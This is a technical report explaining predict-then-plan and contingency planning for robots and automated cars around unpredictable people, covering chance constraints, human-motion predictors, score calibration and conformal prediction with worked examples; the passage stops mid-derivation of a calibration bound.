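# Predict-then-plan and contingency planning under uncertain human behaviour

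## The planning problem and its basic terms

Predict-then-plan is a method for moving a robot or a self-driving car among people whose next movements are uncertain. A prediction program first computes a set of paths that a nearby person might take over the next few seconds. A planning program then searches for a movement of the robot that stays safe whichever of those paths the person follows. The method is attractive because it offers a safety guarantee. If the set contains the person's true path with a known probability, the robot's plan is safe with at least that probability. According to *INTERACT* (2026), predict-then-plan is still the predominant approach in modular self-driving software, where separate components handle perception, prediction, planning and control.

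### A crossing with an oncoming car

An automated car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a junction as another car approaches from the opposite direction. The oncoming driver goes straight on in 90% of such encounters and turns across the automated car's path in 10%. If the driver turns, the two paths cross 30 metres ahead of the automated car, and both cars reach that point at about the same time unless one of them slows down.

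The automated car can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which is 100/8 = 12.5 m. Ignoring reaction time and the length of the car, it can drive another 17.5 m, which takes 1.75 seconds, and still stop short of the crossing point.

These round numbers are illustrative, but the situation is common in the research. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) explains its planner with a three-way junction where a human driver either yields to the automated car or makes an aggressive left turn in front of it.

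### The chance constraint

The usual safety condition is a minimum distance. Write $x_t$ for the position of the automated car at time step $t$, $Y_t$ for the position of the person (here, of the oncoming car), $d$ for the smallest acceptable distance and $T$ for the number of time steps in the run. A run is safe if the distance between $x_t$ and $Y_t$ never drops below $d$. Since the planner has to choose the $x_t$ before anyone knows the $Y_t$, a plan that promised this with certainty would usually be a plan to stand still. Engineers therefore accept a small failure rate α and ask for

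$$P\big(\|x_t - Y_t\| \ge d \ \text{ for every } t = 1,\dots,T\big) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

This is a chance constraint. It requires that, over many such runs, the car comes too close to the person, even once, in at most a fraction α of them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) pose the problem in this form in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, with a general safety function that can represent distance or another requirement. They set the allowed failure rate α to 0.05. In their first experiment, a run had 20 steps of an eighth of a second each, so the whole run lasted two and a half seconds.

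The words "for every $t$" mean that the limit on failure probability applies to the whole run. Many planners, including that of Mustafa and colleagues, impose a weaker condition, which limits the failure probability at each time step separately. Suppose each of 20 steps may fail with probability 0.05. If failures at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one failure in the run would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They are not independent, because a car that is too close at one moment is probably still too close an eighth of a second later. With only the per-step condition, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, make this objection to much of the earlier work.

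A simple fix is to divide the allowance among the steps. With α = 0.05 and 20 steps, each step gets 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality), so the whole run fails with probability at most 0.05. This method is conservative because a collision that lasts five steps is counted five times. As de Groot and colleagues point out, the inflated estimate of risk can leave the planner with no acceptable plan. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) tested a constraint on the whole horizon against two narrower ones at a crossing without traffic rules, and remarked that earlier work rarely examined the choice of constraint thoroughly.

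When the probability $P$ comes from a prediction model, the guarantee holds only under the model's estimate of how people behave, a limitation that de Groot and colleagues state. Suppose a model gives the oncoming car a 4% chance of turning when the real figure is 10%. With α = 0.05, a plan that ignores the turn satisfies the constraint according to the model but may fail in one run out of ten. Lindemann and colleagues avoid relying on such an estimate. They assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, but they do assume that they have recorded paths drawn from the same distribution as the new ones and that the robot's movements do not alter it.

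### Replanning, and the several things a person may do

Planners in this field commonly use model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller finds the sequence of commands over a short horizon that has the lowest cost (for example, in travel time, discomfort or energy) while satisfying the constraints. The car carries out only the first command, then the controller takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

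In a test that Lindemann and colleagues ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, the car replanned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. At that rate, the car in the running example travels 5 m between plans and observes the oncoming car three more times before the 1.75 seconds are up. These new observations help because forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In an experiment by Lindemann and colleagues with simulated pedestrians, a robot that computed its whole path at the start had an average cost of 414 over 500 test runs, and replanning reduced this to 367. The cost penalised high speeds, which also served as a rough measure of the distance travelled.

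Replanning handles small errors well, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster than forecast. The oncoming car poses a different problem because its possible futures fall into two separate groups, going straight and turning across. Researchers call each group a mode, or an intent, meaning one of several distinct things a person may do. The futures within a mode still vary, since a driver may turn early or late, tightly or wide.

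Behaviour with several modes is called multimodal, and its average can be misleading. The average of the straight paths and the turning paths bends slightly towards the automated car's lane, and hardly any driver takes such a path. De Groot and colleagues warn that avoiding only the mean forecast may lead to collisions in practice.

### Two simple answers that fail

The simplest plan for the running example assumes the most likely future, in which the oncoming car goes straight, so the automated car keeps its speed. If the other driver turns, and the turn becomes visible only after the 1.75 seconds have passed, the automated car can no longer stop before the crossing point. Replanning prevents failure when the turn becomes visible earlier, so the failure rate is between zero and 10%, depending on when drivers show that they are turning, and the plan does not guarantee a rate below an α of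 5% or 1%. A plan at the opposite extreme guards against everything physically possible. The oncoming car could turn at any moment and could also stop on the crossing point, so a single fixed plan can never count on that point being free, and the automated car has to brake and wait. This is safe, but in nine encounters out of ten the automated car stops for a car that was going straight, and in a steady stream of oncoming traffic it would never get across.

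Both failures occur in practice. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes an oncoming vehicle that approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the automated car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other vehicle instead left its lane, went straight on and hit the automated car's rear right side. The police found the other driver most at fault, and Cruise maintains that its software had picked the less dangerous of two risks. Still, the plan to stop suited the predicted right turn but left the car in the way when the other vehicle went straight. Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the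 crash.

In the same filing, Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. A chance constraint with α = 0.05 on each turn would permit about 6,200 failures in that many turns. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a failure in the mathematical sense may be a near miss, but 0.05 is plainly a demonstration value that is too high for public roads.

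Excessive caution is called the freezing robot problem. The original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), describes a crowd so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops. That paper argues for a wider definition that would include a car creeping across an intersection. It cites one study in which robots stopped completely only at 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance had already worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55.

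### Prediction sets and the two stages

Predict-then-plan looks for a middle course by guarding against some futures and leaving out others. The futures it guards against form the prediction set, $C$. The coverage of the set is the probability that it contains what actually happens:

$$P\big((Y_1,\dots,Y_T) \in C\big) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Lindemann and colleagues build such a set by drawing a circle around the predicted position at each future time step. The circles usually grow with time, so together they look like a widening tube.

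In the running example, a set that holds only straight-ahead futures has a coverage of at most 90%, however much variation in speed and line it allows. To reach 95%, it must also include at least half of the turning futures, measured by probability, and it then consists of two pieces with a gap between them. A set of everything physically possible has a coverage of 100%, but it again makes the car brake and wait. A useful set is small but still has high enough coverage. Choosing its size requires evidence of how wrong the predictor tends to be, and conformal prediction is a method that sets the size from past errors.

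Put together, the two stages form a short pipeline:

> movements observed so far → predictor → prediction set with coverage 1 − α → planner → a plan that keeps the distance $d$ from every future in the set → first command → new observations, and round again

Information runs through this pipeline in one direction. *JPPD* (2026) puts the point as an approximation. With $r$ for the robot's path, $h$ for the human's path, $\hat h$ for the forecast passed to the planner and $c$ for the scene so far,

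$$p(r, h \mid c) \ \approx\ p(r \mid \hat h, c)\; p(h \mid c).$$

The left side treats the two paths as one joint event, in which each may depend on the other. On the right side, the human's path depends only on the scene, and the robot's path then depends on the forecast of the human's path. The forecast stays fixed during planning, even if the robot's plan, such as speeding up, would lead the oncoming driver to wait. *Driving is a Game* (2025) calls such methods "Human Leader" and judges that they work well in structured traffic but tend to be too cautious. Both papers propose alternatives to the two-stage design, which is a reason to stress its weaknesses, but the one-way flow from forecast to plan is not in dispute.

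### Two senses of "contingency planning"

The literature uses the term "contingency planning" inconsistently. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) introduce predict-then-plan as "also known as contingency planning", and one of their two examples is the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, which produces a single path with no alternatives. In their survey of related work, however, Lidard and colleagues use the term for methods that prepare a separate plan for each predicted behaviour. They start that line of work with Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, whose planner optimises several paths at once because the intentions of the surrounding vehicles are unknown.

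Control engineers generally use that second, narrower sense. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) distinguish contingency planning by its explicit alternative trajectory, whereas robust methods typically make one plan to satisfy every outcome. In their review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as a tree with a common trunk and branches that separate at a branching time. They define the field more broadly, to include backup systems that switch on after a sensor has failed.

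In this report, a contingency plan is a plan with a shared first segment and a separate continuation for each action the person might take. Predict-then-plan is the broader two-stage procedure, whose second stage may produce either a single path or a contingency plan. A contingency plan does not always need a calibrated forecast. For example, Alsterda and Gerdes's controller keeps an escape path ready for a hazard, such as a child who may run into the road, regardless of the hazard's estimated probability.

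## Producing a set of possible futures

The first stage of predict-then-plan needs a model of how people move, and these models differ mainly in how much they assume. A model that assumes only the physical limits of movement produces a large set of possible futures that almost certainly contains the true one. Models that assume people pursue goals, or behave like the people in recorded data, produce smaller sets that can leave out what the person actually does.

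### Everything a person can physically reach

A forward reachable set contains every position a person could occupy at a given future moment, whatever they decide to do. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Bajcsy, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks at speed $v$ and can head in any direction. After time $t$, the set is a disc of radius $vt$ around the starting point.

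The planner receives a region to avoid, without probabilities. If the assumed top speed is right, the region always contains the person's future position, but it soon becomes too large to plan around. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who walks at about 1 m/s in a room 3.66 m square, and a small quadcopter that flies at up to 0.25 m/s. From the middle of the room, the person can reach any corner within 2.6 seconds, while the quadcopter can cover only 65 cm in that time. A planner that looked three seconds ahead and avoided everywhere the person could reach would find no free space in the room.

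For road traffic, engineers use traffic rules to shrink the set. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which it calls set-based prediction. Engineers compute all the space that another car could occupy, then remove the regions it could enter only by breaking a rule. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision-making system for automated cars, forbids its own car from entering the resulting sets. Its guarantee against collisions covers other road users only while they follow the assumed rules. In the Cruise collision, the oncoming vehicle broke them by going straight on from a right-turn lane, so a set limited to legal behaviour would have left out its path.

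Pedestrians are harder to confine with rules, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to model them. Its method builds the reachable set from recorded walks. To keep the set from growing too large, it uses only recordings of pedestrians in the same behaviour mode as the pedestrian now in view, so the set depends on recognising that mode correctly.

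### People who usually choose the better action

The noisy-rational model assumes that people pursue goals, though imperfectly. Write $y$ for the person's present position, $u$ for an action such as a step in some direction, and $Q(y,u)$ for the value of that action to the person. For someone walking to a known goal, Fisac and colleagues set $Q$ to minus the length of the step, minus the distance that remains afterwards. The probability of an action is then

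$$P(u \mid y;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(y,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(y,u')}},$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly people favour the better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action approaches certainty. By applying the formula again at each future step, the predictor produces a map of where the person may be and with what probability.

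The value of β is often treated as a fact about the person. Fisac and colleagues instead use it to measure how well the model explains the person's current movement, and call it model confidence. A person who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but if the robot does not know about the spill, the detour looks irrational under its model. The robot therefore keeps a probability distribution $b(\beta)$, called a belief, over several values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed action:

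$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid y;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid y;\beta')\,b(\beta')} .$$

Suppose a person can take one of two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, and β is either 5 or 0.1. The robot initially assigns probability 0.9 to β = 5, and then the person takes the worse action.

| | β = 5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better action | 0.993 | 0.525 |
| Probability of the worse action | 0.007 | 0.475 |
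| Belief before the observation | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Belief after one worse action | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The belief in β = 5 falls to 0.9 × 0.0067 / (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.475), or about 0.11. Averaged over both values of β, the forecast probability of the worse action rises from about 5% to 42%. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the prediction set for the next step could leave out the worse action before the surprise but must include it afterwards.

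Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls, because the worse action is 71 times as likely under β = 0.1 as under β = 5, while the better action is only 1.9 times as likely under β = 5 as under β = 0.1. The person has to take the better action seven times in a row to bring the belief back above 0.9. Old evidence should also count for less over time, since a person's behaviour can change. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does this by mixing a small share of the initial belief back in at every step.

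Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal, and compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the model was complete, all three performed similarly. When the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the model, the quadcopter with the updated β usually kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When the walkers headed to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the updated β saved several seconds. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the model also assumes that people do not react. The team also demonstrated the method by flying a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, developed the method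 further, analysed its connection to reachable sets, and flew a small quadcopter in the same space as a pedestrian.

The planner of Fisac and colleagues used a collision threshold of 1%. To save computing time, they estimated the collision probability for a full path as the highest probability at any single moment. Under the model, the true probability is at least that high and may be much higher, so a path that meets the threshold can still have more than a 1% chance of collision. They acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

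Updating β also helps only after the person has done something surprising. If the oncoming driver in the running example turns across the automated car's path without warning, the first surprising action is the dangerous turn itself. A low β also doesn't describe every kind of unexpected movement, because it makes the person's steps nearly random. Sixteen steps in independent random directions typically take someone only about four step lengths from the start, but a person walking straight towards an unknown goal ends up sixteen step lengths away. The forecast can therefore give too little probability to the places where that person is heading.

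### Keeping every action above a threshold

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, address this problem by combining a model of people's goals with a reachable set. Their predictor tracks the person's possible positions together with the belief $b$ about the person's goal. At each moment, it keeps the actions

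$$U(y,b)=\{u : P(u\mid y,b)\ge \eta\},$$

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. It discards the other actions and treats those that remain as equally possible. It then computes every position that the person can reach with them, updating the belief along the way. With η = 0, no possible action is discarded. Higher thresholds give smaller sets.

This method tolerates errors in the model's probabilities because it uses the probabilities mainly to sort actions into likely and unlikely ones. Suppose a person takes an action with a true probability of 0.5 ten times in a row, and the model puts the probability at 0.25 each time. Over ten steps, the error makes this sequence look 1,024 times less likely than it is, so a predictor that discards improbable futures may drop it. With η = 0.2, the action counts as likely at every step, whether the model gives 0.25 or 0.5.

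According to Bansal and colleagues, this protection holds when every action that is at least η-likely under the person's true behaviour is also at least η-likely under the robot's current belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through such actions.

In their main example, a person walks between two goals in the robot's model, towards a third that the model omits. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space straight ahead of the person, and the robot hit the person in simulation. The thresholded set included that space even at η = 0.2, and the robot passed safely. The researchers then demonstrated the scenario with a human participant and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot.

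The threshold η has to be chosen carefully, however. If the model correctly gives the oncoming driver's turn a probability of 10% at the moment of decision, η = 0.2 removes it and η = 0.05 keeps it. A high threshold can also reinforce a mistaken belief. If only actions towards one goal pass the threshold, the predicted actions make that goal look increasingly likely, and the set narrows around it. The probability lost in a single step can also be much larger than η, so η is not a failure rate. If twenty unlikely actions each have a probability of 0.01, a threshold of 0.02 removes all of them and loses 20% of the probability.

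### A finite list of intents

Many planners simplify prediction by listing a few things the person may be trying to do. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) considers an automated car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver either goes straight or turns left. The car uses the noisy-rational formula to update the probability of each intent as the driver moves. The planner receives these probabilities and a predicted path for each intent.

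In the running example, the probability of a turn starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the oncoming car slows down, which drivers about to turn do five times as often as drivers going straight. The odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. A second, independent sign that is equally informative would raise it to about 74%.

The starting probabilities matter when the planner has little time to observe the other driver. In one set of simulations, Bajcsy and colleagues used a planner that committed to a single intent after about a third of a second. The smallest gap between the two cars averaged 0.19 m when the initial belief favoured the driver's true intent. When it favoured the wrong one, the average was −1.55 m, meaning the cars overlapped.

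A more basic failure occurs when the true intent is missing from the list. Because the listed probabilities must add up to one, a driver who stops on the crossing point is still treated as either going straight or turning, and one of these may be assigned a high probability. Keeping a joint belief over the intent and β can warn of this, since a low β becomes more likely when no listed intent explains the movement, but it does not show what the person is trying to do instead.

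*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this joint calculation fast enough for a moving robot. The program simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. Lu, Bui and colleagues tested it with up to five people walking between goals in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

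With several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers therefore gave fast movements almost no probability whenever the camera showed a person standing still. This freed up space, but the forecast then largely left out the possibility that a standing person would suddenly set off at speed. The researchers also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

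### Learned predictors and their scores

Neural networks trained on recorded movement do not need a hand-written list of goals. They usually output a few trajectories, each with a score. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) outputs a mixture of modes, each with a probability and a bell-shaped spread around its predicted path. The paper also notes that close interactions between vehicles are rare in recorded data, so predictors trained on it often fail in these situations, which matter most.

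*TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The network generates 64 candidate trajectories from one second of observed movement and a road map. A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps six, each eight seconds long. Training moves the candidate nearest the true path closer to it, raises that candidate's score and lowers the other scores.

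In 11.6% of the test cases, none of the six trajectories ended close enough to the truth to count as a match. When the task was to predict two interacting road users together, the figure was 41.8%. Even a planner that guarded against all six trajectories, regardless of their scores, would miss the true end point at these rates if it guarded against nothing else and used the benchmark's tolerance as its margin.

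Some systems draw random samples of the future instead. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates joint futures for all the road users in a scene and weights them equally when comparing plans, so the choice does not rest only on the most likely future. Sampling can still miss an unlikely mode. If 10% of drivers turn, ten independent samples from a perfect model have a 35% chance of containing no turn. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

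The scores would be more useful if they matched observed frequencies, so that trajectories with a score of 0.1 came true 10% of the time. The common benchmarks do not test this directly. Mean average precision, the main measure on the Waymo data, uses only the order of the scores, so squaring every score, which would turn 0.5 into 0.25, would not change the result. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that scores are not necessarily calibrated and add a training term that improves their ranking. They later describe the scores as well calibrated, but they base this on example plots. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) also relies mainly on mean average precision to assess confidence.

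The Argoverse benchmarks use a measure that depends on the size of the scores, which *Foresight in Motion* (2025) considers especially valuable for planning. It takes the final error of the closest trajectory in metres and adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to that trajectory. *Mode-as-Sequence* lists results for QCNet, an earlier predictor, of 1.29 without the penalty and 1.91 with it, an average penalty of 0.62. Giving each of six trajectories a probability of one sixth would produce a penalty of 0.69, only slightly worse. Part of the difficulty is that several trajectories may lie close together, and the measure rewards giving a high probability to the closest one. A good result therefore does not show that trajectories given a 10% probability occur 10% of the time.

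Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, made a more direct comparison for pedestrians by counting how often a person was actually inside the region where a predictor placed them with a stated probability. On their reliability scale, 100% means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. Six earlier predictors averaged between 83% and 89% on three benchmarks, and the new model between 92% and 98%. The predictors designed mainly for accuracy tended to be overconfident, with regions that were too small. Some of them do not provide probabilities over positions, so the researchers had to estimate these from 10,000 samples, which may account for part of the gap.

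These results apply to each moment separately, so they do not give the probability that a person stays inside the regions for the whole forecast. The new model was also less reliable in crowds, where its regions could be too large.

### Why raw scores cannot serve as a guarantee

A planner that keeps the highest-scoring trajectories until their scores add up to 0.95 does not get a prediction set with 95% coverage. A trajectory is a line that no one follows exactly, so the planner must still decide how much space to allow around it. The scores come from training that rewards the trajectory closest to the truth, and the usual tests mainly check whether the trajectories are ranked correctly. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, finds that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in this field. *AeroCast*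 (2026), which presents a predictor for flying obstacles, notes that most multimodal predictors have their probabilities evaluated only indirectly.

Reliability also varies with the situation. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group, and that a predictor moves between the two over time. The high-error share ranged from 5.9% to 42.3% across the tested models and datasets. For GRIP++ alone, it was 5.9% on one dataset and 32.6% on another. Scores that match the observed frequencies in one place may therefore be badly wrong in another.

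A guarantee about how often a set will contain the true path requires the kind of evidence that conformal prediction uses. That evidence comes from taking recorded encounters that were not used to train the predictor and counting how often the true path fell inside a set of a given size.

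## Calibrating the set so that its coverage is known

The usual version of conformal prediction in robot planning is split conformal prediction, in which engineers train the predictor on one part of the recorded data and measure its errors on another. This works with any predictor, although a poor one results in a larger set. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2002, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

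### From recorded errors to a radius

Suppose the automated car in the running example has to know where the oncoming car will be in one second. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the predictor, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take $N$ recorded encounters that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set. For each one, compute an error score $S_i$, here the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
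3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The radius $q$ is the score of rank $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new encounter, draw a circle of radius $q$ around the forecast position. This circle is the prediction set.

With 100 recorded encounters and α = 0.05, the rank is 95.95 rounded up to 96, so $q$ is the fifth largest of the 100 errors.

### Why the rank fixes the coverage

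The method's one condition is that the $N$ calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed archive.

Under exchangeability, the new encounter's score $S_{N+1}$ is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of all $N+1$ scores. If no two scores are equal, each place has probability $1/(N+1)$. The new score is no larger than $q$ exactly when it comes in place $k$ or earlier, because fewer than $k$ of the calibration scores then lie below it. Therefore

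$$P(S_{N+1}\le q)=\frac{k}{N+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. In the example it is 96/101, or 95.05%. The ordinary 95th percentile of the 100 errors, at rank 95, would give only 95/101, or 94.06%, because the new encounter is one of the 101 cases being ranked.

This argument does not depend on the forecast being accurate. A predictor that forecast every oncoming car to stand still would also reach 95% coverage, but its circle would be about as wide as the distance cars cover in a second. The argument does require $N\ge 1/\alpha-1$, because $k$ cannot exceed $N$. For α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 examples. With fewer, the radius is infinite.

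Exchangeability is easy to lose. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe an engineer who compares two predictors on the calibration set, keeps the more accurate one and calibrates it on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen predictor's errors on that data may be small by luck. Exchangeability also fails if the recordings differ from the new cases, as they may when they come from another city or season, or when people move differently around the robot. Successive moments of one recording are not exchangeable either, since each position depends on the one before. Counting each whole recorded run as one example avoids this last problem.

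### Covering every step of a run

A planner needs the person's whole path to stay inside the set. One way to arrange this is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the allowed failure rate among the steps, using Boole's inequality. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated their tube in this way. The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error at any step:

$$S=\max_{t=1,\dots,T}\|Y_t-\hat Y_t\| ,$$

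where $\hat Y_t$ is the forecast position. If the largest error is no more than $q$, every error in the run is no more than $q$, so there is nothing to divide. The two approaches compare as follows for 2,000 recorded runs, 20 steps and α = 0.05.

| | A radius for each step | One score for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate used for the rank | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Rank | 1996 | 1901 |
| What sets the radius | fifth largest error at that step | 100th largest run score |
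| Smallest possible calibration set | 399 | 19 |

The fifth largest of 2,000 errors depends on a few extreme runs, so it tends to be large and to vary from one calibration set to the next. Dividing α also counts one long departure from the forecast many times.

Some planners still use a separate radius for each step, sometimes without dividing α among the steps. In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) enlarge moving obstacles by a conformal radius at each step for a robot that balances on a ball. They note that covering the whole horizon would require dividing α, which would make the radii larger. Even with the weaker guarantee, the enlargement eliminated the collisions in 30 simulated crossings in which the robot assumed obstacles moved at constant velocity.

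### The shape of the tube

Scoring a run by its largest error, in metres, gives every circle in the tube the same radius. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses a constant radius for the gap between a robot's planned path and its actual one. For forecasts of people, a constant radius wastes space because errors usually grow with time, so the last steps determine the radius. If $q$ is 4 metres, the circle an eighth of a second ahead also has a radius of 4 metres, although errors at that point may typically be 10 centimetres.

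A normalised score corrects this by dividing each error by $\sigma_t$, the typical size of the error at that step, which engineers estimate from the training data. The score is the largest of these ratios, and the radius at step $t$ is $q\sigma_t$. With typical errors of 0.1 m at the first step and 2 m at the last, a $q$ of 2.2 gives radii of 0.22 m and 4.4 m. The early circles become much smaller, but the widest circle cannot be smaller than the constant radius computed from the same runs, because that is the smallest constant radius that contains enough of them.

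*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over several objects and every moment at which the robot makes a new forecast, as well as over time steps, so one value of $q$ covers all the forecasts in a run. It counts a missing forecast as an infinite error. The score can also be the distance to the nearest of several forecast paths, which gives a region in several parts.

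*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces the typical errors with optimised weights. The score is the largest value of $w_t\|Y_t-\hat Y_t\|$ over all steps $t$, and the radius at step $t$ is $r_t=q/w_t$. The weights must sum to one and are chosen to minimise the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores. They are fitted on a separate set of recorded runs, because fitting them to the calibration runs would break exchangeability.

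Since the weights add up to one, $q = 1/(1/r_1+\dots+1/r_T)$, so minimising $q$ means maximising the sum of $1/r_t$. Halving a radius of 0.2 m adds 5 to that sum, while halving one of 4 m adds only 0.25. The optimisation therefore favours tight circles in the near future over tight circles later on. This suits a car that will replan within half a second, but it is not the same as minimising the tube's total area.

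Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on 1,291 simulated pedestrian paths with 20 steps each. They used 50 paths to fit the weights, 596 to calibrate and the rest to measure coverage, and repeated the random split 100 times. In one split, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, so the radius grew about 18-fold over two and a half seconds. For a target of 95%, the weighted tube averaged 95.6% coverage. Calibrating each step separately gave 99.5% and much larger circles. With about 600 examples and a failure rate of 0.0025, the rank formula selects the largest recorded error at every step.

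In a second test, on forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, the coverages were similar (95.3% and 99.3%) but the reduction in size was smaller. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that this is because the pedestrian data contained more extreme errors, on which separate calibration depends.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) measured what whole-trajectory calibration adds to a planner in simulated parking manoeuvres, where a neural network forecast the vehicle's own motion from camera images. It scored each of 1,000 calibration runs by its largest normalised error over all steps and all coordinates of the vehicle's pose. For the lorry with a trailer, each run had 24 steps and four coordinates, giving 96 errors. Dividing α = 0.05 among those errors instead would have required at least 1,919 calibration runs, nearly twice as many as were available.

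With the calibrated tube, the planner parked the lorry in 82.3% of 96 trials, and it caused no collision or other violation in 288 trials across three settings. When the planner checked only the forecast path, its success rate with the lorry fell to 72.9%, and it caused violations in two of the three settings.

The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Calibration used recorded manoeuvres, whereas the planner chooses its own from thousands of candidates and may favour those whose forecasts are too optimistic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage does not hold for all candidates at once. A forecast of another driver avoids this problem if the driver's movements do not depend on the robot's plan.

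### The luck of the calibration sample

The 95% in the rank argument is an average over both new encounters and the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. In practice they collect one set, and a manufacturer may install the resulting radius in every car it sells. If that set happens to contain unusually predictable drivers, the radius is too small on every later journey.

The size of this effect can be calculated exactly when the runs are independent and no two scores are equal. For each run, the share of all possible encounters with a lower score is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the tube is the $k$-th smallest of these $N$ shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $N+1-k$. For α = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the coverage has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Nearly half of all calibration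 sets therefore give a coverage below 90%, though rarely far below.

The minimum of 19 examples looks much worse by this measure. The average coverage is 95%, as the rank argument implies, but the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than 95% coverage is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance of coverage below 90% is 14%.

Engineers can protect themselves by calibrating at a stricter failure rate α′. They choose α′ so that the coverage is at least 1 − α with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of an unlucky calibration sample. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a simple bound on the chance that the coverage falls short of its target by Δ or more:

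$$P(\text{coverage}\le 1-\alpha'-\Delta)\ \le\ e^{-2N\Delta^2}.$$

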